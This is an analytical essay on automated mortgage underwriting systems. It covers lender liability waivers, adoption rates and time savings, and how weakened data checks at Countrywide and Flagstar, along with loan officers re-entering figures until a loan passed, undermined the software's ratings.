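Jeff Butler of Countrywide had expected the enterprises to buy accepted loans with no questions asked, but their promise was narrower. Foote and colleagues describe the early version only in general terms, as a purchase without additional analysis. Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2025), a section of its guide for lenders, gives the current terms in detail, though the contracts of the 1990s may have differed.

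Under the current terms, an "Approve/Eligible" recommendation on the final submission frees the lender from warranting that the loan was eligible for sale to Fannie Mae and that the borrower was creditworthy. In return, the lender must make sure that all the data are complete, accurate and free of fraud, are documented in the file as Fannie Mae requires, and match the final terms of the loan. It must also resolve every condition the system attached to the recommendation. The waiver does not cover the condition, value or marketability of the house.

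When Desktop Underwriter approves a loan, the lender is still responsible for the accuracy of the borrowers' file, but no longer for the judgment that they are creditworthy. For example, the software might today approve the couple from 1990 with an income of $4,000 a month, who might later default. If their file was accurate and the software underestimated the risk, Fannie Mae cannot blame the lender for the credit judgment. If they really earned $3,000, the waiver fails, and Fannie Mae can make the lender buy the loan back.

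Loans that receive "Refer with Caution" get no waiver. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* also withdraws the waiver from an approved loan if the lender has grounds to set the recommendation aside and reaches a different underwriting decision. Fannie Mae therefore bears the cost when a lender follows the software and the software is wrong, but a lender that relies on its own underwriter remains liable for errors. Even a lender that thought its underwriters were as good as the model would have had a reason to follow the model.

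### Too few underwriters

Mortgage applications come in waves. When interest rates fall, homeowners rush to refinance, and a lender may need many more underwriters for a year or two than it will need afterwards. Underwriters take years to train, so a lender can't easily add more at short notice.

Countrywide began developing CLUES in 1991 in response to what Talebzadeh and colleagues called a "serious shortage of qualified underwriters" during a refinancing boom. The company mainly wanted to process more loans per employee, not to change its lending standards. By early 1995 CLUES was handling more than 8,500 loans a month in over 300 branches. If a person needed an hour for each file, that volume would occupy about fifty underwriters full time. Even if CLUES approved only half the files, Countrywide would have needed about 25 fewer underwriters.

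CLUES only imitated underwriters, yet Countrywide, a large lender, was acting on its approvals two years before Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released their systems to the public. A staff shortage was enough to make Countrywide do this before anyone had shown that the system made better decisions than a person.

Automated underwriting also helped smaller firms once the enterprises had made it available to them. American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*, an article from the systems' early years, reported that originators had got through that year's refinancing wave without adding many staff.

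### How quickly lenders adopted the systems

Adoption was slow at first. Loan Prospector had nine corporate users at launch, and Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite an estimate that less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either enterprise's system in the first half of 1997. The table shows how use then grew. The loan counts come from Freddie Mac and, for 2002, from Mortgage Daily's *9.5 Million Loans Underwritten by Loan Prospector in 2003* (2004). The shares are the portion of each enterprise's loan purchases that had gone through its own system. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan collected them from the enterprises' annual reports.

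| Year | Loans run through Loan Prospector | Share of Freddie Mac's purchases | Share of Fannie Mae's purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 38,248 | | |
| 1996 | 203,424 | | |
| 1997 | 528,809 | 22% | 9% |
| 1998 | 2.07 million | 36% | 22% |
| 1999 | 3.03 million | 50% | 39% |
| 2000 | 3.80 million | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 7.38 million | 62% | 59% |
| 2002 | 8.2 million | 60% | 60% |

During the refinancing boom of 1998, Loan Prospector's volume nearly quadrupled, and the share of purchases that went through each system rose by more than a dozen points. The shares kept rising in 1999 and 2000, so lenders that had adopted the software during the boom did not go back to their old methods when it ended. In the next boom, volume almost doubled in 2001, while the shares hardly moved. Freddie Mac's Marcia Davies said the industry originated three times as much in the 2001–03 boom as in the early-1990s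 boom, and she credited technology, including automated underwriting, with making that possible.

Automation had spread further than the figure of around 60 percent suggests, because from the late 1990s both enterprises let some large lenders sell them loans underwritten with other systems. Norwest, for instance, agreed to sell exclusively to Freddie Mac in exchange for permission to use an alternative system. The enterprises had expected wider use of their own software, with projected shares of 80 to 85 percent. Freddie Mac told the trade press during 1999 that its share had passed 75 percent, although its annual report gave a figure of 50 percent for the year.

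The 2023 figure of about two-thirds is not directly comparable with the table, because it is a share of all new mortgages and the table counts only those the enterprises bought. Neither measure shows how many lenders followed the system's recommendation. Both count a file that the system referred to an underwriter, who then approved it, the same way as a file that the system accepted and nobody read afterward.

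Automation also had limits in the subprime market, where lenders charge more to borrowers with weak credit. Subprime lenders showed little interest in the enterprises' systems at first. In 2006, *Automated Underwriting* reported that people still typically underwrote lower-grade subprime loans.

### Promised savings and actual fees

Both enterprises advertised lower costs. Freddie Mac claimed that Loan Prospector cut closing costs by $300 to $650 a loan and estimated that widespread use would save borrowers $2 billion a year. According to McDonald et al., Fannie Mae aimed to cut the cost of making a mortgage by $1,000 and shorten processing from eight weeks to five days.

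Lenders who paid for the systems were less enthusiastic. In November 1995 an approval from Loan Prospector cost about $400. If Freddie Mac's claimed savings left out that fee, a lender could have ended up from $100 worse off to $250 better off on each loan. A representative of Flagstar Bank also listed equipment and training as expenses, and said in 1996 that the efficiencies were only starting to appear. Another lender saw no net saving after licensing and usage fees, but said the systems could lower costs "in volatile periods". InterFirst's representative said in 1997 that the company loved Loan Prospector but that the system was "still not cost-effective".

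Neither enterprise accepted the other's decisions, so a lender that wanted to compare the two buyers had to run each loan through both systems and pay twice. Most lenders chose one system or continued to underwrite by hand. A representative of Fleet Mortgage said the company had started with Desktop Underwriter largely because it sold about 60 percent of its business to Fannie Mae. The software also connected poorly with lenders' own computer systems, so many lenders could not use it at the point of sale, where it would have saved the most work.

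Fannie Mae reported a more favorable result, a 14 percent rise in productivity since 1995. It measured productivity by dividing the industry's yearly loan volume by the number of people working in mortgage banking. This ratio is a poor measure of the software's effect because it also rises whenever a refinancing boom brings in loans faster than lenders can hire. A fair test would compare lenders that had the systems with similar lenders that did not.

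Freddie Mac later made the system cheaper to try by waiving the assessment fee when an ordinary loan received a "caution" on its first submission, according to National Mortgage News' *Freddie Revises LP to Qualify More Borrowers*. Before that, a lender could pay for the software's assessment and then also pay an underwriter to evaluate the loan.

### How much time the systems saved

Economists at two Federal Reserve banks have measured processing times, and their results appear to conflict. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, in a paper published by the Dallas Fed, compared the first lenders to use Loan Prospector or Desktop Underwriter with similar lenders that had adopted neither, using home purchase loans from before and after 1994. The time from application to closing fell by 3.6 days more at Loan Prospector's first users than at the comparison lenders, and by 3.0 days more at Desktop Underwriter's.

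In a Boston Fed paper, Foote and colleagues found no fall in processing times for purchase loans. Processing times for refinancing, however, dropped sharply between 1995 and 1998 and drifted lower until 2005. They later lengthened, but were still about 10 business days shorter than before 1995.

The two findings can both be true because they measure different things. The Dallas estimate measures what a small group of lenders gained from adopting a system by 1996, while the Boston estimate covers the whole market over many years. A gain of three or four days at a few lenders would barely show in a national average. Buyers and sellers also choose a closing date to suit their moves, so a quick credit decision often doesn't change it. The Boston figure for refinancing reflects everything that sped up lending in those years, so it can't be credited to automated underwriting alone.

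On either estimate, the gain fell far short of Fannie Mae's goal, which implied cutting about seven weeks from the process. Collecting documents, valuing the house and arranging the closing took much of the time, and a fast credit decision did not shorten those steps.

The largest effect in the Dallas data was on the speed of refusals. Loan Prospector's first users turned applicants down 11.3 days sooner than the comparison lenders did, and Desktop Underwriter's first users 6.2 days sooner. Underwriters may have had fewer files waiting, or lenders may have begun to treat a "caution" as nearly final and stopped looking for strengths that might save the application. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

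Newer records suggest that a referral still takes time. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that loans from 2018 and 2019 with an automated approval closed 3.6 days sooner than loans underwritten without a system. Loans that a lender made although the system had not approved them took six days longer. The estimates adjust only for loan size and borrower income, so part of the difference may arise because the files that go to a person tend to be more complicated.

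*The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018) examines lenders that had moved much more of the process online than their competitors. These lenders' share of the US market grew from 2 percent in 2010 to 8 percent in 2016. They processed applications about 20 percent faster than other lenders, and their loans did not default more often. When demand for mortgages jumped, they increased lending more readily. Most of their competitors probably used automated underwriting too, so the study measures the advantage of automating the rest of the work. It supports the view that automation helps most by adding capacity in busy periods, when Countrywide had been short of it in the early 1990s.

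### What underwriters did afterwards

Tricia McClung, the Freddie Mac vice president in charge of Loan Prospector, said in 2002 that manually underwriting every loan was "a distant memory". Most of the work that remained on an accepted file was checking. Under Fannie Mae's current terms, Desktop Underwriter issues a findings report listing messages and conditions, and the lender's staff have to clear each one and put the evidence in the file. If the borrower's income, assets or debts change before closing by more than a set tolerance, staff have to enter the new figures and submit the loan again. If they find information that contradicts what they entered, they have to investigate.

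This is skilled work, but it is different from deciding whether a weak credit record matters when the borrower has large savings.

Lenders also checked some things less thoroughly. Roger Conley of Fannie Mae told American Banker in the early years that lenders were confirming employment by word of mouth for a fifth to a quarter of new loans, instead of requiring a pay stub or tax form as the old method always had.

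Human underwriters still exercised judgment on the files that software referred to them. American Banker's *Automation to Make Loans Cheaper and Quicker*, an early forecast, predicted that the biggest lenders would win low-risk customers with bargain prices, while smaller lenders would turn to riskier borrowers, whose loans would need more labour and earn more profit. An underwriter at one of these smaller lenders would mainly see applications that software had not approved. Loans also became harder for any one employee to know. Berry, speaking for Countrywide in BankTech, said that with so many complex products on the market, no loan officer would understand every option. Countrywide responded by developing more software to match borrowers with loans.

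### The return of liability after 2008

When house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used their contracts with lenders to demand more repurchases of incorrectly underwritten loans. An opinion piece in National Mortgage News, *Need for Speed Played Big Role in Mortgage Crisis*, called this an "aggressive putback campaign". If the terms of an accept recommendation resembled today's, it gave lenders limited protection, because a wrong income or a missing document could undo it.

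The rules for these demands were vague. *Representation and Warranty Framework*, a summary by the enterprises' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), states that the enterprises had significant discretion to decide whether a loan was defective and what the lender should do about it. It adds that the resulting uncertainty can lead lenders to adopt credit overlays, which are a lender's own requirements on top of the enterprises'. For example, a lender might refuse borrowers with scores below 660 even when the software accepts them.

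Overlays show that lenders could tighten control when they expected to pay for mistakes. But an overlay is another cutoff, so it reduces a lender's exposure without anyone judging more files. The lender turns down borrowers just below the line regardless of their other strengths.

Foote and colleagues argue that the repurchase demands also made lenders follow the enterprises' rules more carefully, which probably lengthened processing times. New disclosure rules took effect in the same period, so the slowdown has more than one cause.

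Lenders' liability began to fall again in September 2012, when the enterprises introduced time limits on repurchase requests for new loans and clearer guidance on which defects could prompt them. Under the 2012 framework, according to Freddie Mac's *Loan Coverage Advisor FAQ*, the company gives up its right to demand a repurchase for certain breaches if the loan meets set criteria. Freddie Mac expanded this protection in 2014. Some warranties still last for the life of the loan, and Freddie Mac issued guidance to its sellers on those covering misstatements, omissions and inaccurate data.

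In 2016 Fannie Mae introduced Day 1 Certainty, a programme that offered lenders relief from the time of sale when its tools had validated parts of the file. The current rules extend the protection to most of the facts that lenders had previously had to guarantee:

- **Income.** If Desktop Underwriter validates the borrower's income against a verification report, Fannie Mae will not hold the lender responsible for its income calculation or for the integrity of the data in the report.
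- **Employment and assets.** The same kind of relief covers the borrower's job up to closing and the savings needed for the purchase.
- **Undisclosed debts.** Some approved loans carry relief for debts that the borrower hid, but not for hidden mortgages.
- **Property value.** Fannie Mae's *Representations and Warranties on Property Value* (2023) offers relief on certain appraisal and value warranties, and Freddie Mac can waive the appraisal on some loans and release the lender from warranties on the home's value, condition and marketability.

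A lender loses Fannie Mae's validation relief if it has conflicting information and does not act on it. When an approved vendor's tool calculates self-employment income, the lender also loses the relief if it manually overrides the result, even if an underwriter has good reason to think the figure is wrong.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy the loans, demanded tighter control after they suffered large losses. They later gave lenders relief from liability again, loan by loan, wherever they could rely on their own tools instead of the lender's word. They still have a strong interest in accurate data, but a lender's employee has less reason to check a fact that the system has already validated.

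### Cost, liability or accuracy

Accuracy explains less of the shift than the comparisons with human underwriters would suggest. Lenders could not see Loan Prospector's formula, and many of the first adopters chose Desktop Underwriter when it still mostly applied Fannie Mae's manual rules. Early users of the two systems differed mainly in which enterprise they had been selling to. A lender choosing mainly on accuracy would have had reason to prefer Loan Prospector whichever enterprise it sold to. Accuracy mattered more to Freddie Mac, which had to bear the losses on the loans it promised to buy and grew more generous as its models improved. Foote and colleagues give accuracy more weight, listing it with lower cost and less biased decisions among the reasons lenders embraced the systems.

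Workload best explains when lenders came to rely on automated underwriting. Since 1995, Freddie Mac had promised to buy the loans that its Loan Prospector system accepted, but most lenders did not rely on the system until a boom overwhelmed their staff. In calmer periods, the savings were small enough that lenders complained about the fees.

Relief from liability best explains why lenders stopped reading accepted files and did not resume after the boom. A short-staffed lender might have used software to sort its files and still had someone review the accepted ones when business slowed. But once a loan was sold, that review would have protected mainly the buyer. After 2008, lenders became more careful when the enterprises began returning loans. This fits the liability explanation, but the defaults may also have reduced lenders' confidence in the models.

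Relief from liability makes it harder to explain why some lenders also relied on the enterprises' systems for loans they kept, since wrongly accepting one of those loans cost the lender its own money. These lenders may have trusted the models, or wanted to be able to sell the loans later. Running a second underwriting process for a minority of their business would also have been expensive.

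## How checks on the data weakened

An accept protected the lender only if the facts in the file were true, and the rating was only as good as the figures entered. The 2006 blog post *Automated Underwriting* said a recommendation is invalid if bad figures get in because an underwriter ignores warning signs, skips verification, or commits fraud. The post called rising mortgage fraud and sloppy underwriting a real concern, about a year before defaults set off the crisis.

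### Where the inputs come from

Some inputs are much easier to falsify than others. On a fully documented loan, the main ones have these sources and checks:

| Input | Who supplies it | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score and payment record | Credit bureau | Comes directly from the bureau |
| Debts | Credit bureau and applicant | Staff compare the application with the credit report |
| Income and job | Applicant | Pay stubs, tax forms, or a call or letter to the employer |
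| Savings | Applicant | Bank statements or confirmation from the bank |
| Value of the house | Appraiser hired by the lender | Staff review the appraisal |
| Whether the buyer will live there | Applicant | Mostly the applicant's word |

A credit bureau has no stake in whether a particular loan closes, and the lender's staff don't type in its score. The income figure comes from the applicant, who wants the house, and is entered by a loan officer or processor, who may earn more if the loan closes. The lender protects itself by having a second person compare the documents with what the first person typed. It has hardly any protection against a buyer who falsely claims to be planning to live in the house. Foote and colleagues note that someone buying an investment property may make this claim to get a lower rate.

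### Loans without proof of income

Reduced-documentation loans removed some of these checks. On a stated-income loan, the applicant declared an income and the lender did not ask for proof. These loans made sense for people such as shop owners, whose earnings are hard to document, but they also let people whose income was too low for the loan qualify by overstating it.

The system could still return an answer, because it needed a number and the lender gave it one. Take the couple from 1990 again, who earn $4,000 a month and would pay $1,100 for housing and $400 on other debts:

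| Monthly income entered | Housing costs ÷ income | All debts ÷ income |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 (true) | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| $5,000 (overstated) | 22% | 30% |

With a monthly income of $4,000, the couple exceed the old 36 percent limit on total debt, and with $5,000 they are well under it. Their credit score and loan-to-value ratio stay the same, so nothing else in the submission contradicts the false income. A model can allow for the missing proof of income only if the lender enters the type of documentation and the model's developers had records of how such loans performed.

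Without a pay stub, a lender can only check whether the stated income is plausible for the borrower's job. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (2015), which argues the government's case against Countrywide, describes this as a task for the experienced judgment of a trained underwriter. Stated-income loans therefore needed more human review than documented ones.

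Freddie Mac's models had found that the DTI predicted default only weakly, but that finding came from loans on which lenders had normally verified the income. It shows that a borrower with a true DTI of 45 percent is not much riskier than one at 35 percent, other things being equal. A lender who cited it to argue that income hardly mattered would have had little evidence about the risk of a borrower who enters 35 percent when the real figure is 70, or about how reliably people who lie on an application repay.

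### Reported incomes in 2005 and 2006

National data suggest that the incomes lenders recorded became less accurate during the housing boom. Lenders report borrowers' incomes to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and the Census Bureau separately asks households what they earn. Foote and colleagues cite a 2012 comparison of the two by Avery and others. In 2005 and 2006, average incomes on the mortgage records were up to 30 percent higher than those in the Census survey in California, Hawaii, Massachusetts, Nevada and New York. The gap was no more than 10 percent in 2000, and again in 2009 and 2010.

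Foote and colleagues caution that fraud may not explain the whole gap. A lender reports only the income it relied on to approve the loan. If a couple can qualify for a cheap house on one salary, nobody may bother to document the second. When prices rise, the same couple need both salaries to qualify, and their reported income goes up although nobody has lied.

This can explain why reported incomes rose, but it less easily explains why they rose so far above those in the survey. Documenting a second salary raises reported income only to the household's total. The survey may understate incomes somewhat, and the borrowers in the two sources may differ, which would account for a gap of up to 10 percent in ordinary years. The additional gap in 2005 and 2006 looks more like overstatement, though the comparison can't show how much of it came from borrowers, brokers or lenders' staff.

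### Countrywide's High-Speed Swim Lane

The best-documented case of a lender removing its data checks is Countrywide's, which had built the CLUES underwriting system in the early 1990s. After the subprime market collapsed in 2007, Countrywide switched its subprime division, Full Spectrum Lending, to making prime loans for sale to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In August 2007 the division introduced a process called the High-Speed Swim Lane (HSSL, which some people pronounced "hustle"). The division's chief operating officer, Rebecca Mairone, ran the process.

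Most of what follows comes from the government's brief and from Rakoff (2015), in *Memorandum Order*, the trial judge's decision to uphold the jury's verdict. The brief is one side's argument, though it cites the trial record throughout, and the judge was required to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the verdict. The brief describes how the division handled a prime loan before and after the change:

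| Step | Before | Under the Swim Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the borrower's data in CLUES | Loan processor | Loan processor |
| Rate the credit risk | CLUES | CLUES |
| Check the data after an accept | Underwriter | The same loan processor |
| Confirm that the loan meets CLUES's conditions | Underwriter | The same loan processor |
| Clear the loan to close | Underwriter | The same loan processor |

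CLUES rated the credit risk of accepted loans both before and after the Swim Lane. Before the change, the underwriter's remaining job was to make sure that the rating was based on true information. The Swim Lane eliminated that job, and one employee now typed in the income, confirmed that it was correct and approved the loan.

One of the programme's guiding principles was "Loans Move Forward, Never Backward." Full Spectrum suspended its training and certification requirements so that processors could start at once, and some received underwriting authority without completing basic underwriter training. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, when the company did provide training, it relaxed the requirements because too few processors could pass. In October 2007 the division extended the process to more loans, and later to stated-income loans, for which the processor alone now judged whether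 an undocumented income was reasonable.

Changes to pay also favored speed over quality. Mairone suspended a penalty that had cost processors money when their loans scored badly for quality. From August 1 the division paid bonuses for speed and for the number of loans funded, with a target of thirty loans per person per month. It later cut base pay, so employees depended more on the bonuses. When a colleague, Edward O'Donnell, passed on staff fears that the company would "just fund everything and worry about it later", Mairone replied, "sounds like it may work."

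### What Countrywide's own reviews found

Countrywide still had two reviews that could catch errors. The division checked a selection of loans before funding them, and a separate corporate department audited loans afterwards.

The reviews before funding found that 41 percent of the pilot loans were "high risk", meaning they had serious problems that could make them unsaleable if not fixed. By the autumn of 2007 the figure was well over 80 percent. Rakoff also cites evidence that staff corrected only 5 percent of the errors behind these findings before the loans closed.

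On November 29, 2007, Mairone reduced the reviews further. She ordered that the quality reports go only to her and that processors no longer be told of their errors. She also suspended on-site coaching and eliminated the mandatory checklists that guided processors through underwriting tasks.

The corporate audits classed about 30 percent of the division's loans from the first quarter of 2008 as "severely unsatisfactory", meaning ineligible for sale to buyers such as the enterprises. The government puts the industry norm at 4 percent. Full Spectrum responded by offering its staff incentives to get these findings overturned. The Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Sues Bank Of America For Over $1 Billion* (2012) alleged that this effort cut the reported rate from about 37 percent to 13 percent. One method was to challenge a finding that a stated income was unreasonable, which the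 division could have reversed if the auditors could not prove the income false. The auditors would often have lacked such proof for loans made without income documents.

For the trial, the government's experts randomly sampled at least 28,882 Swim Lane loans that Countrywide had sold to the enterprises. They judged 42.8 percent of the sample to be materially defective, which would mean about 12,400 defective loans overall.

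The company argued, with some justification, that the reviews before funding mostly caught procedural irregularities. If more than 80 percent of loans had serious errors and staff fixed only 5 percent of the errors, most loans would have closed with an error in the file. Yet later audits found about 30 percent of loans unfit for sale, so many of the earlier errors evidently did not make a loan unsaleable. That rate was still several times the industry norm, and an independent department did the audits.

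It is harder to establish how much of the damage came from removing the underwriters. The defence wanted to show that Countrywide's other loans were just as bad, which would have been very relevant to this question, but the trial judge excluded the evidence as irrelevant to whether the company had committed fraud. The government presented figures showing that Full Spectrum's rate of defective loans in early 2008 was more than twice that of other Countrywide divisions, and an internal review attributed the decline in loan quality to the Swim Lane's practices. This is good evidence that the change made things worse. But Full Spectrum had just switched from subprime to prime lending in a falling market, so the other divisions are an imperfect comparison. The figures also count loans that broke the rules, whether or not the borrowers stopped paying.

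### The verdict and its reversal

O'Donnell filed a whistleblower lawsuit in February 2012, and the federal government brought its own claims that October. By then Bank of America owned Countrywide. The government sued under FIRREA, a 1989 statute that permits civil penalties for certain frauds affecting federally insured banks. After a trial of about a month, a jury found Countrywide, Bank of America as its successor, and Mairone liable on October 23, 2013. In July 2014 Judge Jed Rakoff imposed penalties of $1.27 billion on the bank and $1 million on Mairone.

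According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bank of America's Countrywide ordered to pay $1.3 billion* (2014), Countrywide's lawyer, Brendan Sullivan, conceded that the loans were faulty. His main defence was that the company had created the process to speed up prime loans after moving away from subprime.

On May 23, 2016, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit reversed the judgment. Davis Polk's *Second Circuit Reverses $1.3 Billion Penalty* (2016), a law firm's memo to clients, explains the reasoning. Countrywide had promised in its contracts that the loans it sold would be of investment quality. Knowingly breaking that promise is a breach of contract, but it is fraud only if the company never intended to keep the promise when it made it, or if it told separate lies later. The government had tried to prove neither. It had argued that Countrywide made the promise again with each sale,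 but the court held that the company made it only once, when it signed the contracts.

The court based its ruling on the timing of intent and did not find that the loans were sound or that the Swim Lane was a reasonable process. If a lender signs a sales contract in good faith, later dismantles the checks that made its promises true, and keeps selling, the buyer's usual remedy under this ruling is to enforce the contract, chiefly by making the lender buy back the bad loans. The buyer must first find those loans, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought far too many to review each one beforehand and checked only a limited number afterwards.

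Several of the government's 2012 claims remain allegations. The complaint said that processors had widely falsified CLUES data, which would be the most direct example of false inputs producing an accept. The trial evidence described above shows that processors could approve their own entries and had reason to cut corners, but not how often they invented figures. The complaint also alleged that the enterprises lost more than $1 billion and that the process continued through 2009, though the government's 2015 brief says it ended in May 2008.

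### Flagstar and the loans that people underwrote

At Countrywide, an accept from the software gave managers an excuse to remove the underwriter, which might suggest that the software was to blame. Flagstar Bank, a Michigan lender, is a useful comparison because its case concerned loans that people had underwritten manually.

The FHA lets approved lenders commit its insurance to loans the agency has not reviewed. In return, a qualified underwriter at the lender must examine each manually underwritten file and certify having done so. In February 2012, Flagstar agreed to pay $132.8 million to settle a government lawsuit over these certifications, according to HUD (2012), the housing department that runs the FHA.

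Flagstar admitted that its underwriters had not always reviewed all the documents they said they had. In some cases, less qualified "underwriting assistants" had decided on their own whether a loan met conditions concerning the borrower's income, assets and credit. Flagstar also admitted that false certifications had led the FHA to insure ineligible loans, which caused losses when the borrowers defaulted. The conduct went back to 2002.

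The government also alleged that Flagstar set daily quotas and paid its staff for exceeding them. Ten underwriters each earned at least $30,000 extra in 2008, and one earned more than $82,000. The government said that the manually underwritten FHA loans these ten approved that year had a higher default rate than Flagstar's average. Flagstar's admissions did not cover the quotas, and the loans being compared may have differed in other ways.

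Checks at Flagstar weakened much as they did at Countrywide, though Flagstar did not rely on an automated system's decision. Both lenders passed the risk of their loans to others through sale or insurance, moved document checks to cheaper staff, and rewarded volume. Automation made this easier at Countrywide because the system's acceptance of a loan had already settled the credit question, so the remaining work could look clerical. At Flagstar, a qualified underwriter's signature served the same purpose.

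The bank eventually paid less than the original settlement amount. It owed $15 million within thirty days and the rest only when its finances recovered. Volkova (2021), in *Flagstar-DOJ Amend Settlement Over False Certifications*, reported a final payment of $70 million, which is consistent with the $48 million saving reported in American Banker's *How Flagstar Bank shaved $48 million from crisis-era DOJ settlement*.

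### Re-entering the data until the loan passes

Court cases show what happened at lenders that the government chose to sue. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) offers a more systematic view, because it covers all 242,011 consumer loan applications that a large European bank received from May 2008 to June 2010, and the bank's computers recorded every attempt to score an application. The average loan was €13,700, much smaller than a mortgage.

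The bank had removed all human discretion from its lending decisions. A loan officer entered the applicant's income, expenses, assets and debts, and the system combined them with other data into a rating from 1 (best) to 24. The system refused any loan rated worse than the cutoff, and the officer could not override it. But the officer could change the data and ask for a new rating. Officers earned a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary based on the volume and terms of their loans, and defaults did not reduce it.

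In one case from May 2009, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and existing debts of €23,000 and got a rating of 12, one step worse than the cutoff of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. After changing the debts to €19,000, which made the loan fail again, the officer put the figure back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

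Officers ran 442,255 ratings for the 242,011 applications, an average of 1.83 per application. About 20 percent of all ratings fell below the cutoff, but only 13 percent of final ratings did. An officer may have an honest reason to run a second rating, such as a typing error or a debt that the customer has paid off. Two further results show that honest corrections don't fully explain the drop.

First, officers made noticeably more attempts for applicants who had just missed the cutoff than for those who had just passed, although the two groups were nearly identical. When the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the jump in attempts moved to the new cutoff, which would not have happened if officers had only been correcting typing errors. The bank left its officers' sales targets unchanged, so they had to make the same volume of loans to fewer eligible customers.

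The second is that loans with more attempts defaulted more often. The study tracked the 116,969 loans that the bank made, following them until May 2011. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts, which is a fairly large difference, went with a default rate 10 to 15 percent higher, after adjusting for features of the loan, the customer and the officer. If similar loans normally defaulted 2 percent of the time, the rate would rise to 2.2 or 2.3 percent. If the changes had been honest corrections, they should have made the data more accurate and the loans no riskier than their ratings implied. Loans also defaulted more often when the officer made the attempts in quick succession, and when the changes lowered the customer's costs and debts, which are easier to fudge than income.

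The effect is modest, and it is an average over many innocent attempts and some dishonest ones. After making the loans, the bank checked a random sample of files against the customers' documents. But its official systems kept only the last set of figures, so an auditor saw one clean submission. The full history remained only in a risk-management system that the bank rarely used and most officers did not know about. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), describes the manipulation as widespread.

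Agarwal and Ben-David (2013), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied the effect of volume-based pay on officers who keep their discretion. A large bank moved some of its small-business loan officers from fixed salaries to pay based on volume. Those officers made 31 percent more loans, and the likelihood of default rose by 28 percent. The two studies cover different products and can't be compared closely, but together they suggest that officers who lose discretion over the decision can still influence it by adjusting the borrower's figures.

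A mortgage lender has more legitimate reasons to resubmit a file, because it must update the data if the borrower's finances change before closing. The number of submissions is therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty for a mortgage. A lender or loan buyer that kept every version could still look for suspicious cases, where a file was refused and then accepted minutes later with a smaller debt.

### Data that nobody retypes

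Paper files were never a secure check either. The applicant can alter a pay stub before giving it to the lender, and the employee who compares it with the application may be in a hurry or on commission. Verification from source records avoids relying on either of them. With the applicant's permission, the lender gets income from an employer's payroll records and savings from the bank, and the system compares these with the application or uses them directly. Fannie Mae's Day 1 Certainty programme rewards lenders for using such records.

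If the European bank had obtained its customers' debt figures from their creditors, the officer could not have changed €23,000 to €10,000. At Countrywide, a processor who confirmed figures she had typed herself would have done less harm if the income had come from an employer's records. For people with ordinary salaries and bank accounts, today's inputs may well be better than those an underwriter took from a paper file in 1990.

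The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The gap between incomes on mortgage records and in the Census survey had already shrunk by 2009, years before Fannie Mae's programme, so the newer tools can't have caused that improvement. It could have come from stricter demands for ordinary documents, or from lower house prices that made it easier to qualify honestly. Source records also cover some borrowers better than others. Cash earnings and a self-employed person's business costs are harder to confirm than a salary, and a private debt may not appear in any database. Lenders still have to take the applicant's word that they will live in the house, because that depends on what the buyer does after closing.

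## What human review and overrides add

Even with accurate data, the software can rate a loan wrongly. The remaining check is a person who reads the file and can disagree with the rating. Freddie Mac's comparisons from the 1990s suggested that underwriters added nothing to the software's rating on one batch of doubtful loans. Later research covering millions of applications found that the value of human review depends on what the reviewer knows and who pays for the reviewer's mistakes.

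### Overrides in two directions

In a high-side override, a lender refuses an application that the system accepted. In a low-side override, the lender approves one that the system did not accept. The word "override" fits the refusals better, because an underwriter who approves a referred file has only done the job that the referral calls for.

Anyone with the system's answers and the lender's decisions can count overrides, but judging them is harder. If a lender approves a loan against the system's advice, the payment record eventually shows whether that was wise, but if it refuses a loan the system accepted, it has no payment record to check.

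Fewer defaults after a review do not settle the matter either. Suppose 1,000 applications reach a reviewer, and 100 of them would turn into bad loans. Two reviewers each refuse 300:

| | Bad loans refused | Good loans refused | Loans approved | Approved loans that go bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Reviewer A | 30 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 700 | 10% |
| Reviewer B | 60 of 100 | 240 of 900 | 700 | 5.7% |

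Reviewer A stops thirty bad loans, but the lender could have had the same result by rejecting loans at random. Reviewer B does better than chance. A review adds information only if it stops a larger share of the bad loans than of the good ones. When it does, the loans that pass have a lower default rate than the loans that would have passed without the review.

### How often lenders disagree with the system

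*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025), published in the Journal of Finance, gives the fullest count. Since 2018, all but the smallest lenders have had to report each applicant's credit score, DTI and LTV to the government, along with the result from any AUS they used. The study uses the confidential version of these records for 2018 and 2019. It covers nearly 9 million applications for ordinary thirty-year fixed-rate mortgages that lenders ran through Desktop Underwriter, Loan Product Advisor or TOTAL, the FHA's scorecard.

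The 2024 working paper by Bhutta and colleagues breaks the lenders' decisions down by the system's answer:

| | AUS accepted | AUS did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8.37 million | 0.57 million |
| Lender denied | 6.9% | 60.4% |
| Lender approved | 93.1% | 39.6% |

Lenders and systems disagreed on about 9 percent of applications in these years. By these figures, lenders denied roughly 578,000 applications that the systems had accepted (high-side overrides) and approved about 227,000 that the systems had rejected (low-side overrides). An accept was a strong sign that the lender would approve the application, but the systems accepted so many that high-side overrides made up more than 60 percent of all denials.

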